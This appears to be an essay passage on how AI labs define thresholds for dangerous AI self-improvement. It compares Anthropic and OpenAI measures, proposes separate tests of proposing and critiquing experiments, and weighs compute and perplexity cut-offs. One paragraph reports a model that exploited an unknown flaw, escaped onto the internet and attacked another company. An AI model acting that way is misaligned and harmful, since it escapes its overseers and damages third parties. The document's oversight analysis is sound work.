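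Outcome measures have the advantage of counting progress that AI and people make together. If AI supplied the ideas and people rejected the bad ones, no model could replace the researchers, but progress might still double, and that would count under Anthropic's rule. Google DeepMind likewise expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" and not from a model alone. But an outcome may come too late to serve as a warning, and OpenAI calls its own measure of faster progress a lagging indicator.

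Doubled progress is also hard to define. Anthropic means twice the rate of progress in "aggregate" capabilities, so measuring it requires combining many abilities on a scale where equal steps represent equal progress. Anthropic's example avoids this problem by measuring inputs instead of capabilities. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple over some period, together they give a ninefold increase. Doubling the rate means two ninefold increases in the same period, or 81-fold. But on a capability index, whether progress has doubled can depend on how the index spaces its points.

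Anthropic admits that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026 it also wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Testing the two skills separately could help, because one low score can be enough to show that a model is below the threshold. In the product example, a model that finds fewer than half of the flaws can't reach the threshold alone, however good its ideas are. This test doesn't measure what the model could do with a better critic.

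OpenAI's threshold would also benefit from separate scores for proposing experiments and for spotting failed ones. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the framework for giving no criterion for a "superhuman research-scientist". It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5. The two scores would give outside evaluators something more definite to check.

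*AdvancedMathBench* already measures the two skills separately for mathematical proofs. A similar test for AI research could use a laboratory's unpublished records. A model would propose experiments for a problem the laboratory had worked on, then read old proposals without their results and identify which ones failed and why. About half of the old proposals should be successes, to expose models that reject everything.

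### When a simple threshold is good enough

Thresholds defined in words are easy to dispute. Fortune (2026) reported an argument in July over whether an OpenAI model had crossed the Critical threshold after it exploited an unknown flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if this didn't count. Another view was that the model might have to exploit a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. Whether a training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations is much harder to dispute, and a developer can estimate the number before training starts.

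Pachocki makes a related case for perplexity. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026), he thinks ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and easy to game. Kaplan objects that companies could game perplexity too. Perplexity is also harder to check than it looks, because each company measures it on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at one company isn't comparable with 0.8 at another. Outside evaluators could fix this by testing every model on the same secret text.

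If the skills rise together, every model's profile lies on a single rising curve, the pattern that state-trace analysis tests for. Each model then dominates the ones below it on the curve, so if one model is in the region, all the models above it are too. A cut-off on generation alone therefore picks out exactly the same models as the full region.

Real models scatter around such a curve, and the scatter determines how well a simple cut-off on generation scores works. Suppose critique scores are usually 0.1 below generation scores, give or take 0.1. In the product example, the best critics then become dangerous at a generation score of 0.71 and the worst at 0.81. A cut-off at 0.71 catches every dangerous model and imposes unnecessary safeguards on only a few others. If the scatter is 0.4 instead, models become dangerous at generation scores anywhere from 0.57 to 1. A low cut-off then imposes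 unnecessary safeguards on many harmless models, and a high one misses dangerous ones.

The scatter is likely to matter most near the threshold, because models of similar overall strength differ relatively more in their mix of skills. It will also grow if developers train a model specifically for one skill. The rule fails when models are paired, even if every model lies close to the curve.

Simple thresholds can also go out of date. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably soon pass the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the European Commission hadn't committed to one.

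An old, low threshold is still useful as an easy way to trigger closer tests. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. OpenAI would likewise use perplexity alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). For H and J, those tests would have to include one model checking the other's proposals.
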